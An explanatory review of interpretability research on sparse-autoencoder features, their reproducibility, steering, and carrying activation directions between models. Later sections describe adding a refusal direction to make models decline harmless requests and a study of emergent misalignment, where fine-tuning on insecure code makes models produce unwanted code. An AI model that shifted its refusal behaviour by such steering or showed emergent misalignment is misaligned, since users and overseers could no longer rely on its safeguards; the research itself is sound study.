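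The layer 29 feature was inactive on the café paragraph because it responds to "coff", and the tokenizer treats "coffee" as a single token. When the researchers steered against the feature, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a funeral scene. Steering strongly toward it did make the model write about coffee. The feature seems to promote words that begin with "coff", so its label misidentified what activates it and described only part of its effect on the output.

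Ronge and colleagues argue that such cases undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts, which is a fair criticism for anyone who relies on the labels. But a feature for a string of letters is easy to understand once someone has identified it, so the coffin example is stronger evidence against automatic labelling than against the SAE. The climate feature is more troubling because it is active almost everywhere, so no short description fits it.

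Similar labels did not predict similar behaviour either. Layer 18 alone had five coffee features. For each one, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label, such as "latte art" for café culture. The intended feature gave the strongest response to only two of the five sets. Because the features overlap so much, a user who wants to control a model's talk of coffee has no obvious way to choose one by its label.

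### Layer, strength and context

Three features in different layers had exactly the same label, "references to coffee". Their effects on "My favorite drink is" show how much depended on layer and strength:

| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cocktails, then coffee | Cocktails | Cocktails |
| 5 | Garbled | Coffee | Cocktails |
| 10 | Garbled | Coffee | Coffee |
| 20 | Garbled | Coffee, slightly odd | Coffee |
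| 30 | Garbled | Garbled | Coffee |
| 50 | Garbled | Garbled | Garbled |

After a wider but informal look, Ronge and colleagues concluded that steering works best in the middle layers, makes the output chaotic in early ones and has little effect in late ones. Some of this pattern may come from how they define steering strength. They multiply the feature's vector directly by the strength, and they report that coffee features activate more strongly in deeper layers, so a strength of 5 is probably smaller relative to the feature's usual activation at layer 29 than at layer 6. Because the strength isn't scaled to the feature's maximum activation, a strength of 10 in this experiment is not comparable to Anthropic's ten times the maximum.

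The effect also depended on the prompt. With the Morocco feature strengthened, the model answered a question about a North African country with "Morocco" instead of "Algeria", but it responded to "My day starts" by repeating the word "morning". Other features did not produce the expected answer at some strengths. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature labelled as being about pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at all three strengths tested. Templeton and colleagues had warned that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, but reported no evidence of this in Claude.

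The smaller surprises need more data because each result is one 70-token continuation whose words the model chose partly at random. The researchers fixed the seed, but even the unsteered continuation about cocktails differs between two of their tables. A switch from baseball to soccer could therefore be noise that any small disturbance would cause. Repeating each prompt many times, with and without random directions of equal size, would show whether it is. The garbled text and the coffin result are harder to dismiss as noise.

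### What a test on Llama can say about Claude

The successful results show that interpretable, steerable features can be found without Anthropic's model or private tools. The failures show that a plausible automatic label is not always enough to predict what a feature does. Anthropic did not claim that labels are enough for every feature, but its choice of examples could easily give that impression.

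The failures do not establish how often Claude's features are mislabeled. To apply their results to Claude, Ronge and colleagues assume weak universality, here the idea that models trained on similar tasks and data learn similar features. Even if this holds, the two set-ups differ in other ways. Claude 3 Sonnet had been fine-tuned, or trained further to turn a text predictor into an assistant, while the Llama model had not. Anthropic's largest dictionary was also about a thousand times the size of a Llama Scope dictionary. Larger dictionaries make finer distinctions. In Claude, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to eleven in the largest. A larger dictionary for Llama might have separated photographic exposure from exposure to danger, or it might have added more near-duplicates. Retraining an SAE on the same model can also change the features it finds, and labels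 based on general text can mean something different in clinical notes.

Neither team reports what share of randomly chosen features both activate and steer as their labels predict. Anyone could measure this in Llama, but only Anthropic could in Claude 3 Sonnet. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern in safety-critical uses. They are right if people pick features by label and apply them untested, but the concern is weaker if people first check each feature on the task.

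They also recommend judging features by their effects on output instead of by the texts that activate them. In support, they cite Anthropic's paper, which found a correlation of only 0.12 in Claude between how active a feature was and how much ablating it mattered. The recommendation is sensible, but the figure is weak support for it. It comes from two prompts, and it measures whether strongly active features matter to one next word. A feature can be accurately labeled and highly active, yet have no bearing on whether the model predicts Sacramento or Albany.

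### Predicting which steering vectors will fail

Directions built from labelled examples can be just as erratic, but their training examples can help predict this. Two geometric properties predicted how reliably Braun could steer each of the 36 behaviours.

One is the agreement among pairs mentioned earlier. To see why it matters, imagine activations with two numbers, and three pairs of examples for each of two behaviours:

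| Behaviour | Differences within pairs | Average | Cosine of each with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.97, 0.97, 1 |
| B | (10, 2), (6, −2), (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.98, 0.95, −1 |

Behaviours A and B produce the same steering vector. It describes every pair well for A, but for B it points the wrong way on the third question, so adding it could make the model less likely to show the behaviour on similar questions.

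The other property is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations, measured by the distance between their averages along the vector relative to the spread within each group. High agreement doesn't guarantee good separation. If every pair differs by (1, 0) but the questions are scattered over 20 units in that direction, the agreement is perfect and the groups still overlap almost completely. Braun found steering more reliable for behaviours with better separation, and attributes the failures to using one fixed vector for a behaviour that the model represents in a more complicated way. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions in one model, so low agreement and poor separation are better treated as warning signs of unreliable steering than as proven causes.

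Steering moves scores in the wrong direction often enough that an average can be misleading. If steering raises a score by 3 on 70 questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 30, the average gain of 1.5 hides the 30 questions that got worse. Braun recounts that Tan and colleagues also found some behaviours they could not steer at all, partly because models favoured certain answers, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen 14B Chat, which suggests that the problem comes more from the behaviours and their datasets than from either model.

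More than one vector can steer a behaviour well. Braun built vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt, and they performed about equally well despite pointing in clearly different directions. The number of examples used to build a vector also matters. In Anthropic's paper, Templeton and colleagues tried difference-of-means vectors in seven cases where an SAE feature had steered Claude successfully, and the vectors worked in only two. But they built each vector from just one or two examples of the concept, whereas Braun used 250 pairs. Templeton and colleagues note that with more data, such vectors might do as well as SAE features or better.

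## Training the same sparse autoencoder twice

The Golden Gate Bridge and coffee features each came from a single trained SAE, so it is unclear whether a second training run would have found them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the dictionary's starting values. For Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the roughly 131,000 features in one run's dictionary had a counterpart in the other run. If SAEs recovered a fixed list of the concepts a model uses, as some researchers had hoped, the two runs should have agreed far more.

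### Deciding when two features are the same

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run has no special relation to feature 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose computed the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other. They then paired the features one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible, using an efficient procedure called the Hungarian algorithm. The best overall pairing sometimes separates a feature from its nearest neighbour:

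| Cosine similarity | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

A1 is closest to B1, but pairing them leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.10. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65. A simpler rule matches each feature to its nearest neighbour, so A1 and A2 both match B1. In practice, the two rules matched nearly the same share of features.

Paulo and Belrose ran the pairing once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. That threshold is demanding, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M would typically reach only about 0.15. Even so, 42 percent of features passed in SAEs with 32,768 features. The similarities fell into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs,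 so most of the features that failed were well below the threshold.

Comparing a dictionary with more runs turned up counterparts for more of its features, but the number grew slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

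Two features can have a high cosine and still be active on different text. Suppose that two SAEs each have one feature active only in English text and another active only in French, and that all four features point in the same direction. The English feature in one SAE and the French feature in the other have a cosine of 1 but are never active together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can also point in perpendicular directions yet always be active together.

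Such cases seem uncommon among the matches that researchers count. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), matched features in Pythia 70M were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

### How the type of SAE changes the result

Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90 percent of features recurred. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and standard SAEs, with ReLU and an activity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose mostly used top-k SAEs. When Paulo and Belrose trained both types on GPT-2, agreement between runs was higher for the standard SAEs. Among top-k SAEs, agreement fell with a larger dictionary or a larger $k$ and rose with longer training. Lim and colleagues compared three seeds and also found less agreement at larger $k$. About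 64 percent of features recurred in both other runs when $k$ was 64, 56 percent at 128 and 3 percent at 256, although at 256 most of the dictionary was rarely or never active.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replaced the yes-or-no comparison of two runs with a probability for each feature. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and took one as the anchor. For each of its features, they counted the number $X$ of the $N = 95$ other runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The estimated chance of reappearance is

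$$\hat{p} = \frac{X}{N}$$

A feature with counterparts in 57 runs scores 0.6. The researchers called a feature stable if it scored at least 0.95, which requires counterparts in at least 91 runs, and unstable if it scored at most 0.05, which means counterparts in no more than four. Most features scored close to 0 or 1, and the average was about 0.75.

They used this measure to compare types of SAE. In the table, "variation rebuilt" is the share of the variation in GPT-2's activations that the SAE reproduces. JumpReLU is a type of SAE that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

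| Type | Active features per token | Variation rebuilt | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

With a similar number of active features, the ReLU SAEs are much more stable than the top-k SAE but reconstruct activations less well. When reconstruction is similar, at about 86 percent, the ReLU SAEs are still more stable, but they need 91 active features where the top-k SAE needs 32. A researcher who wants to describe each activation with few features therefore has to accept lower reproducibility.

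Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about top-k SAEs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, they report an average cosine of about 0.80 over all one-to-one pairs. This is compatible with the lower figures because it is an average, not the share of pairs that pass the threshold. If 42 percent of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.69, the average would be 0.80, but only 42 percent would pass.

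Song and colleagues also give conditions under which top-k SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from order and scale. The main conditions are that the SAE reconstructs its input perfectly and that the data contain enough different combinations of features. In artificial data with 16 true features, top-k SAEs with the right size and $k$ recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs, which is the reverse of the ranking in GPT-2.

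The reversal may be partly due to not knowing the right settings for a real model. In another artificial test, the researchers gave SAEs 160 entries for 80 true features. The entries still matched the true features at 0.95, but separate runs matched one another at only 0.77, because several good approximations were possible and runs could end up with different ones. Runs can therefore disagree because the dictionary has more entries than there are true features, even when every run has found the right features.

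### What stable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen SAE features and put the resulting reconstruction of the activation back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often than stable ones (on average, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent), so the researchers compensated by switching off four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still made little difference to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did considerably more damage.

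Stable features thus carry most of the useful signal in ordinary web text. The test is less informative about rare subjects, because a feature for an unusual disease could matter greatly in the few texts that mention the disease but have almost no effect on an average over all texts.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic explanations of unstable features often described spelling, such as the substring "Tor" at the start of a word, while those of stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or topics. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of explanations for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable features. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy.

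However, a good explanation does not reliably predict whether a feature will recur. The researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic explanations of these SAEs' features could still score highly, but almost none of the features were stable.

### Different features, same subspace

An unstable feature may be noise, or it may be one of several good descriptions of something that every run has found. Suppose that one run finds the three coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

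$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

These directions also have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between an axis and one of these directions is the direction's entry for that axis, so each axis has a cosine of 2/3 with two of the directions and −1/3 with the third. Every best match has a cosine of 0.67, below the 0.7 threshold, so the matching rule finds no shared features even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

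The training objective may barely favor one set over the other. The first run represents the activation (3, 3, 0) with strengths of 3, 3 and 0, and the second with strengths of 4, 1 and 1. Both rebuild it exactly, and the strengths add up to 6 in each case, so the activity penalty is the same too. Only the first dictionary can rebuild the activation (3, 0, 0) exactly, using one axis. The second would need strengths of 2, 2 and −1, and ReLU doesn't allow negative strengths. Runs are therefore most likely to learn different directions when several of the underlying features usually occur together and seldom alone.

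Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of such shared subspaces in GPT-2. They trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on a run with a different seed. The main dimensions of the unstable directions in one run also accurately described the unstable directions in other runs.

However, the subspace is fairly large. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable directions fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable directions. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59 percent of an arbitrary direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The classifier is better evidence than this overlap, because it could not have transferred if unstable features pointed in random directions.

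To test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, the researchers built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty of the features could point in any direction, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. Top-k SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly and found them again in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the subspace that the SAEs learned for them was more similar between runs than chance would predict.

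This model shows that crowding features into a small subspace can make them unstable. But even here, different choices within the plane cannot fully explain the instability. Directions up to about 45 degrees apart pass the 0.7 threshold, so four evenly spaced directions in a plane would include a match for any other direction in it. The reappearance rate of 0.25 suggests that the learned features also had components outside the plane or covered little of it. For real models, Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that shared subspaces are one source of instability.

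### Weight regularisation

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights to try to reduce the number of equally good solutions. In top-k SAEs for Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the share of surviving features that recurred under the strict encoder-and-decoder rule from less than 2 percent to about 35 percent.

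The penalty also eliminated about 90 percent of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in the SAE that the researchers examined most closely. Two percent of the full dictionary is about 330 features, and 35 percent of 1,699 is about 600, so the number of recurring features seems to have risen much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would behave similarly, but they did not train one. Song and colleagues saw lower agreement in oversized dictionaries, which supports this suspicion.

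Steering also appeared to improve. A judge model rated 13.0 percent of attempts successful with the penalty and 6.3 percent without it. But the researchers steered only with features that had a valid explanation. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalised SAE. Counting attempts for the excluded features as failures would reduce the penalised SAE's success rate from 13.0 to 8.0 percent, removing most of its advantage.

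The baseline in this experiment was also unusually low. Fewer than 10 percent of the ordinary SAE's features passed 0.7 even on their decoder directions alone, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64 percent for the same model and layer. They used a dictionary half the size and may have trained for a different length of time. Among the features they could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15 percent after 50 million tokens of training to 76 percent after a billion.

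### More data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on less data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the table shows the percentage of features that matched the reference under the strict rule. BatchTopK is a form of top-k that applies its limit to a batch of tokens instead of to each token.

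| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the features have settled. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more extreme case, in which reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between runs was within 1.5 percent of the similarity between random dictionaries.

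The percentages in the table may be higher than they would be if the SAEs had used different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random values. Shared starting values can make features look more reproducible than they are. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs that all turned out to have the same seed.

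More data may not remove the disagreement completely. To do so, there would have to be a single best dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its entries, and training would have to find it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the first condition identifiability. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training in GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

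They had more success pooling features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained an SAE that started from them. This SAE had fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. The drawback is having to train several SAEs to obtain one.

Lim and colleagues offer a way to identify doubtful features without a second training run. Six statistics from a single run together predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which features would recur. The best single statistic, with an AUROC of 0.816, was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. The predictor also worked on larger Pythia models, but less well on GPT-2, and all of these models are far smaller than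 Llama 3 8B.

### An SAE for hospital records

The problem is more serious when a feature has a clinical name. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied FlatASCEND, a 14.5-million-parameter model that predicts the next entry in a patient's record. It reads coded events such as laboratory results, diagnoses and drugs instead of sentences. They trained top-k SAEs with 3,072 features on its activations, and only 21 percent of features recurred across three seeds at a cosine of 0.7.

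They attribute the low figure to the small model and narrow vocabulary. But Paulo and Belrose found that smaller models tend to have more shared features, so the model's size is not a convincing explanation.

In records from intensive care, one feature responded to high levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, along with high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement. This feature predicted death better than any other single feature. Another feature combined three classes of sedatives given to patients on ventilators. Both patterns make clinical sense, but Sainsbury and colleagues describe such features as illustrations and warn against treating them as robust biomarkers.

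The dictionary also lost useful information. Using only the first 48 hours of intensive-care records from one dataset, MIMIC-IV, a simple classifier predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.836 from the SAE features and 0.914 from the original activations. The number of entries in the record alone gave 0.864. With records from the whole stay, the SAE features reached 0.997, but the end of a record can contain orders for comfort care that almost reveal the outcome. When the researchers altered features linked to treatment, the effects exceeded those of random controls in three of four conditions, but the differences were not statistically significant.

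### A named feature from a single run

A feature that appears in only one run can still support claims about the model. Its direction is a fixed vector, and the effect of adding or removing that vector doesn't depend on whether another SAE finds it. Researchers changed Claude's behaviour by strengthening the bridge feature, and that result would still hold if no second run found the feature. Someone who finds the troponin feature can likewise report which records activate it and how well it predicts death in new patients.

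The name "the model's troponin feature" would go too far, because it implies that FlatASCEND itself divides its activity that way. Training the autoencoder again might spread the same information over several features, each with a different plausible name. For the same reason, the number of coffee features in a dictionary is a poor guide to how many coffee concepts the model has, and a feature missing from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

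The most direct check is to train a second SAE with another seed, look for the feature's counterpart, and test whether the two are active on the same tokens and have the same effect on the output. If there is no single counterpart, a few features of the second SAE may together rebuild the original direction, as the three tilted directions rebuild each axis. This counts as agreement only if few features are needed, because enough entries from a dictionary of thousands can rebuild almost any direction.

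## Carrying directions between 110 pairs of models

A difference of means avoids the instability of SAE features, but it is specific to one model. Finding the same direction in another model normally means collecting labelled examples and starting again. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map between two models could replace that work. They carried directions between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. When they fitted the map on suitable prompts, most carried directions worked about as well as the target model's own.

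### Fitting the map

The researchers ran the same prompts through a source model and a target model. From each they kept the last token's activation at a matching depth, scaled to length one. They then used ridge regression to find a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that predict the target's activation $y$ from the source's activation $x$:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_i \|y_i - (x_iW + b)\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

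The first term penalises poor predictions and the second penalises large entries in $W$. The second term is necessary because $W$ is very large and the researchers fitted it on only a few thousand prompts. Activations have 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B and 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B, so a map between them has about 17 million entries.

The basic map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine sources, including school mathematics, law and programming. The regression uses only pairs of activations, so nobody has to label the prompts for the concept.

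### Three tools and a measure of recovery

The first tool was a refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it should make a model decline harmless requests.

The second tool was a correctness direction. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged the differences. They used this direction to choose among given answers, picking the one with the highest projection, and never to steer the model. They built the third tool, a sentiment probe, from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

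To carry a direction, they multiplied it by $W$. The offset $b$ drops out because a direction is a difference between two averages. They compared the carried direction with the target's own, or native, direction:

$$R = \frac{\text{carried} - \text{baseline}}{\text{native} - \text{baseline}}$$

Suppose a model normally declines 2 percent of harmless prompts, its own refusal direction raises this to 92 percent, and a direction carried from another model raises it to 47 percent. The recovery is then (47 − 2)/(92 − 2), or 50 percent.

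Recovery can also be far below zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the native correctness direction raised accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 53 to 69 percent. If a carried direction reduced the model to guessing among four answers, accuracy would fall to 25 percent, and recovery would be (25 − 53)/(69 − 53), or −175 percent.

### How much carried over

The table gives average recovery in percent, except for sentiment, where it gives accuracy. The targets' own probes had 89.5 percent accuracy on sentiment. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions.

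| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| The same, plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| School mathematics only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | 0 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |
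| Control: random direction in the target | 1 | −150 | −6 | 52.2 |

The controls recovered at most 1 percent of the refusal effect, so the carried direction's effect did not come from a general disturbance to the model. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions raised recovery from 54 to 102 percent. The lowest recovery in 500 such runs was 44 percent.

In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B for three jobs related to computer programming while adding a refusal direction from Qwen2.5 7B. Llama listed three jobs when they carried the direction through the ordinary map, but with the map with added prompts it replied "I can't help with that information", exactly as it did with its own refusal direction.

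The researchers measured the 102 percent recovery at one strength per target, the lowest at which the native direction made the model decline at least half of the harmless prompts. This figure does not mean that carried directions are better than native ones. Averaged over all strengths, recovery was 95 percent with the added prompts and 67 percent with ordinary questions alone. The researchers also left out Mistral 7B as a refusal target because it declined only 9 percent of harmful prompts without steering.

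Model size and family mattered little for refusal once the map included the added prompts. The 1-billion-parameter Llama's direction recovered 101 percent of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter one. Size mattered more for correctness on ARC, where the two smallest source models recovered between −25 and 89 percent, depending on the target, while every larger source recovered at least 86 percent on average. When the map included only ordinary questions, recovery varied widely by target even for refusal, from 12 percent in Qwen2.5 7B to 81 percent in Gemma 2 2B.

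Carrying a refusal direction saves no labelling, because someone still has to choose harmful and harmless prompts for the map. A difference of means computed in the target model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97 percent. Carrying a correctness direction is more useful, because the map needs candidate answers but nobody has to mark which are right. With 200 unlabelled questions, the carried ARC direction did about as well as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. The best direction the researchers could build in the target without labels did worse on ARC than no direction.

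### The coverage score

To see why a few extra prompts matter so much, suppose that the two models correspond linearly, so that $y = xA + b$ for some matrix $A$. Let $\delta$ be the source's direction. Applying the formula to the source's two averages and subtracting gives the target's native direction, $\delta A$.

Ridge regression does not recover $A$ exactly, because the penalty shrinks its estimate. Describe the source's activations with perpendicular axes along which the training prompts vary independently, and let $s_i$ be the total squared variation along axis $i$. The regression keeps this fraction of whatever lies along that axis:

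$$\frac{s_i}{s_i + \lambda}$$

If the prompts vary a lot along an axis, the fraction is close to 1. If they never vary along it, the fraction is 0, because the regression has no evidence about where the axis should go in the target. Write $\tilde\delta$ for the source direction after each component has shrunk in this way. Apart from noise, the carried direction is $\tilde\delta A$ instead of $\delta A$. The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that survives:

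$$c = \frac{\|\tilde\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Take $\delta = (3, 4)$ and $\lambda = 1$, and suppose the prompts' variation is 9 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The regression keeps 0.9 of the first component and 0.2 of the second, so $\tilde\delta$ is (2.7, 0.8) and $c$ is 0.56. Its direction also changes, with a cosine of 0.80 to $\delta$. If new prompts raise the variation along the second axis to 9, $\tilde\delta$ becomes (2.7, 3.6). It is still shorter than $\delta$ but points the same way, and the researchers rescale directions before using them.

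Armstrong and colleagues prove a limit on the angle $\theta$ between the carried and native directions, again apart from noise:

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

$\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the direction and the pair of models. In the best case, $\kappa = 1$, the angle is at most about 28 degrees for a coverage of 0.88 and 6 degrees for 0.995. If $\kappa$ is large, the limit may not rule out any angle.

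| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal coverage | ARC coverage | TruthfulQA coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Plus similar prompts from other datasets | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Plus prompts like those the tool works on | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

For each tool, recovery rises with coverage. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 percent. Coverage depends on the format of the prompts as well as their subject. The map built from ordinary questions recovered only 16 percent of the gain, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer, but the ordinary prompts contained only questions.

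The score is less useful for comparing tools or models. Recovery was 54 percent for refusal at a coverage of 0.88, but 88 percent on ARC at a lower coverage of 0.83. Among refusal maps fitted on ordinary questions, coverage was unrelated to how well each pair of models transferred (rank correlation −0.05). The score can indicate that a map needs more varied prompts, but it does not predict how well a particular transfer will work.

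### Why earlier maps failed

Coverage also explains a failure that three of the same researchers had reported earlier in the year. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted maps on TruthfulQA for 20 pairs of models and applied them to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average activation and negative for anything worse. The maps averaged 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on GSM8K, while maps fitted on GSM8K averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces in the models and that each kind needs its own map.

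The later study found the same collapse in maps fitted on one subject, much as hallucination detectors can fail outside the subjects they were trained on. These maps averaged 0.48 on new prompts from their own subject and −1.94 on the other eight. But a single map fitted on all nine subjects averaged 0.47, almost as good as nine separate maps, which refutes the claim that each subject needs its own map. The subspaces could still be perpendicular, which would explain the collapse, because prompts from one subspace would give no information about how to map another.

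*Thinking in Different Spaces* also tried to correct a "student" model's errors on questions that a "teacher" model answered correctly, by blending the teacher's translated activation into the student's. This fixed 14 to 50 percent of the errors on TruthfulQA, depending on the pair. These are the best results from 128 combinations of layers and strengths, and the teacher's activation for a question may simply contain the answer. A map's $R^2$ had almost no correlation with how many errors it fixed (−0.07), so a close fit between activations does not guarantee a useful effect on behaviour.

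### A mapped direction that did no better than chance

Results for another kind of direction were much less encouraging once controls were included. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated requests, an effect called emergent misalignment. Syed measured this effect by counting how many of 115 prompts drew unwanted code, and used the difference between the mean activations of the fine-tuned and original models as the misalignment direction.

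Subtracting the fine-tuned Qwen model's own direction reduced its count from 70 to 32, while random directions of the same length changed it by at most 2. Syed then used ridge regression to carry directions between models. Six of the 12 carried directions reduced the count, by 13 to 46 prompts. The one from Gemma reduced Qwen's count from 70 to 27, more than Qwen's own direction had. But in all six cases, a random direction of the same length had at least half the carried direction's effect.

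In Qwen, random directions had almost no effect in the first test but a large effect in the second. The most likely explanation is that the carried vector was much longer, and pushing that far in any of many directions would disrupt the output. Syed suggests instead that the target model may be especially sensitive to disturbance near its misalignment direction. In either case, the drop from 70 to 27 is not evidence that Gemma's misalignment direction has a counterpart in Qwen.

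This is consistent with the refusal result. Syed fitted each map on only 115 prompts, tested it on the same prompts, and worked at the models' final layer. Syed also seems to have fitted the maps using only activations from the original models. If so, the fitting data contained little of the shift that fine-tuning caused, and we would expect poor transfer based on the coverage argument. Nobody has tested whether adding activations from fine-tuned models would fix this.

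### Ten behavioural axes in five families

Researchers can also compare directions from different models without fitting a map. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) ran the same 300 prompts, called anchors, through models from five families. For each model, they subtracted the average anchor activation from each anchor's activation, then computed each direction's cosine similarity to the results. This turns every direction into a list of 300 numbers, whatever the size of the model.

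The comparison covered ten behavioural axes, including refusal, mathematics, toxicity, sentiment and two kinds of bias. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the lists for the same axis had an average cosine of 0.79. Gemma's average with the other four was only 0.19. Its mathematics axis still matched fairly well, at about 0.62, but its axes for science and factual questions had slightly negative cosines, between −0.03 and −0.14.

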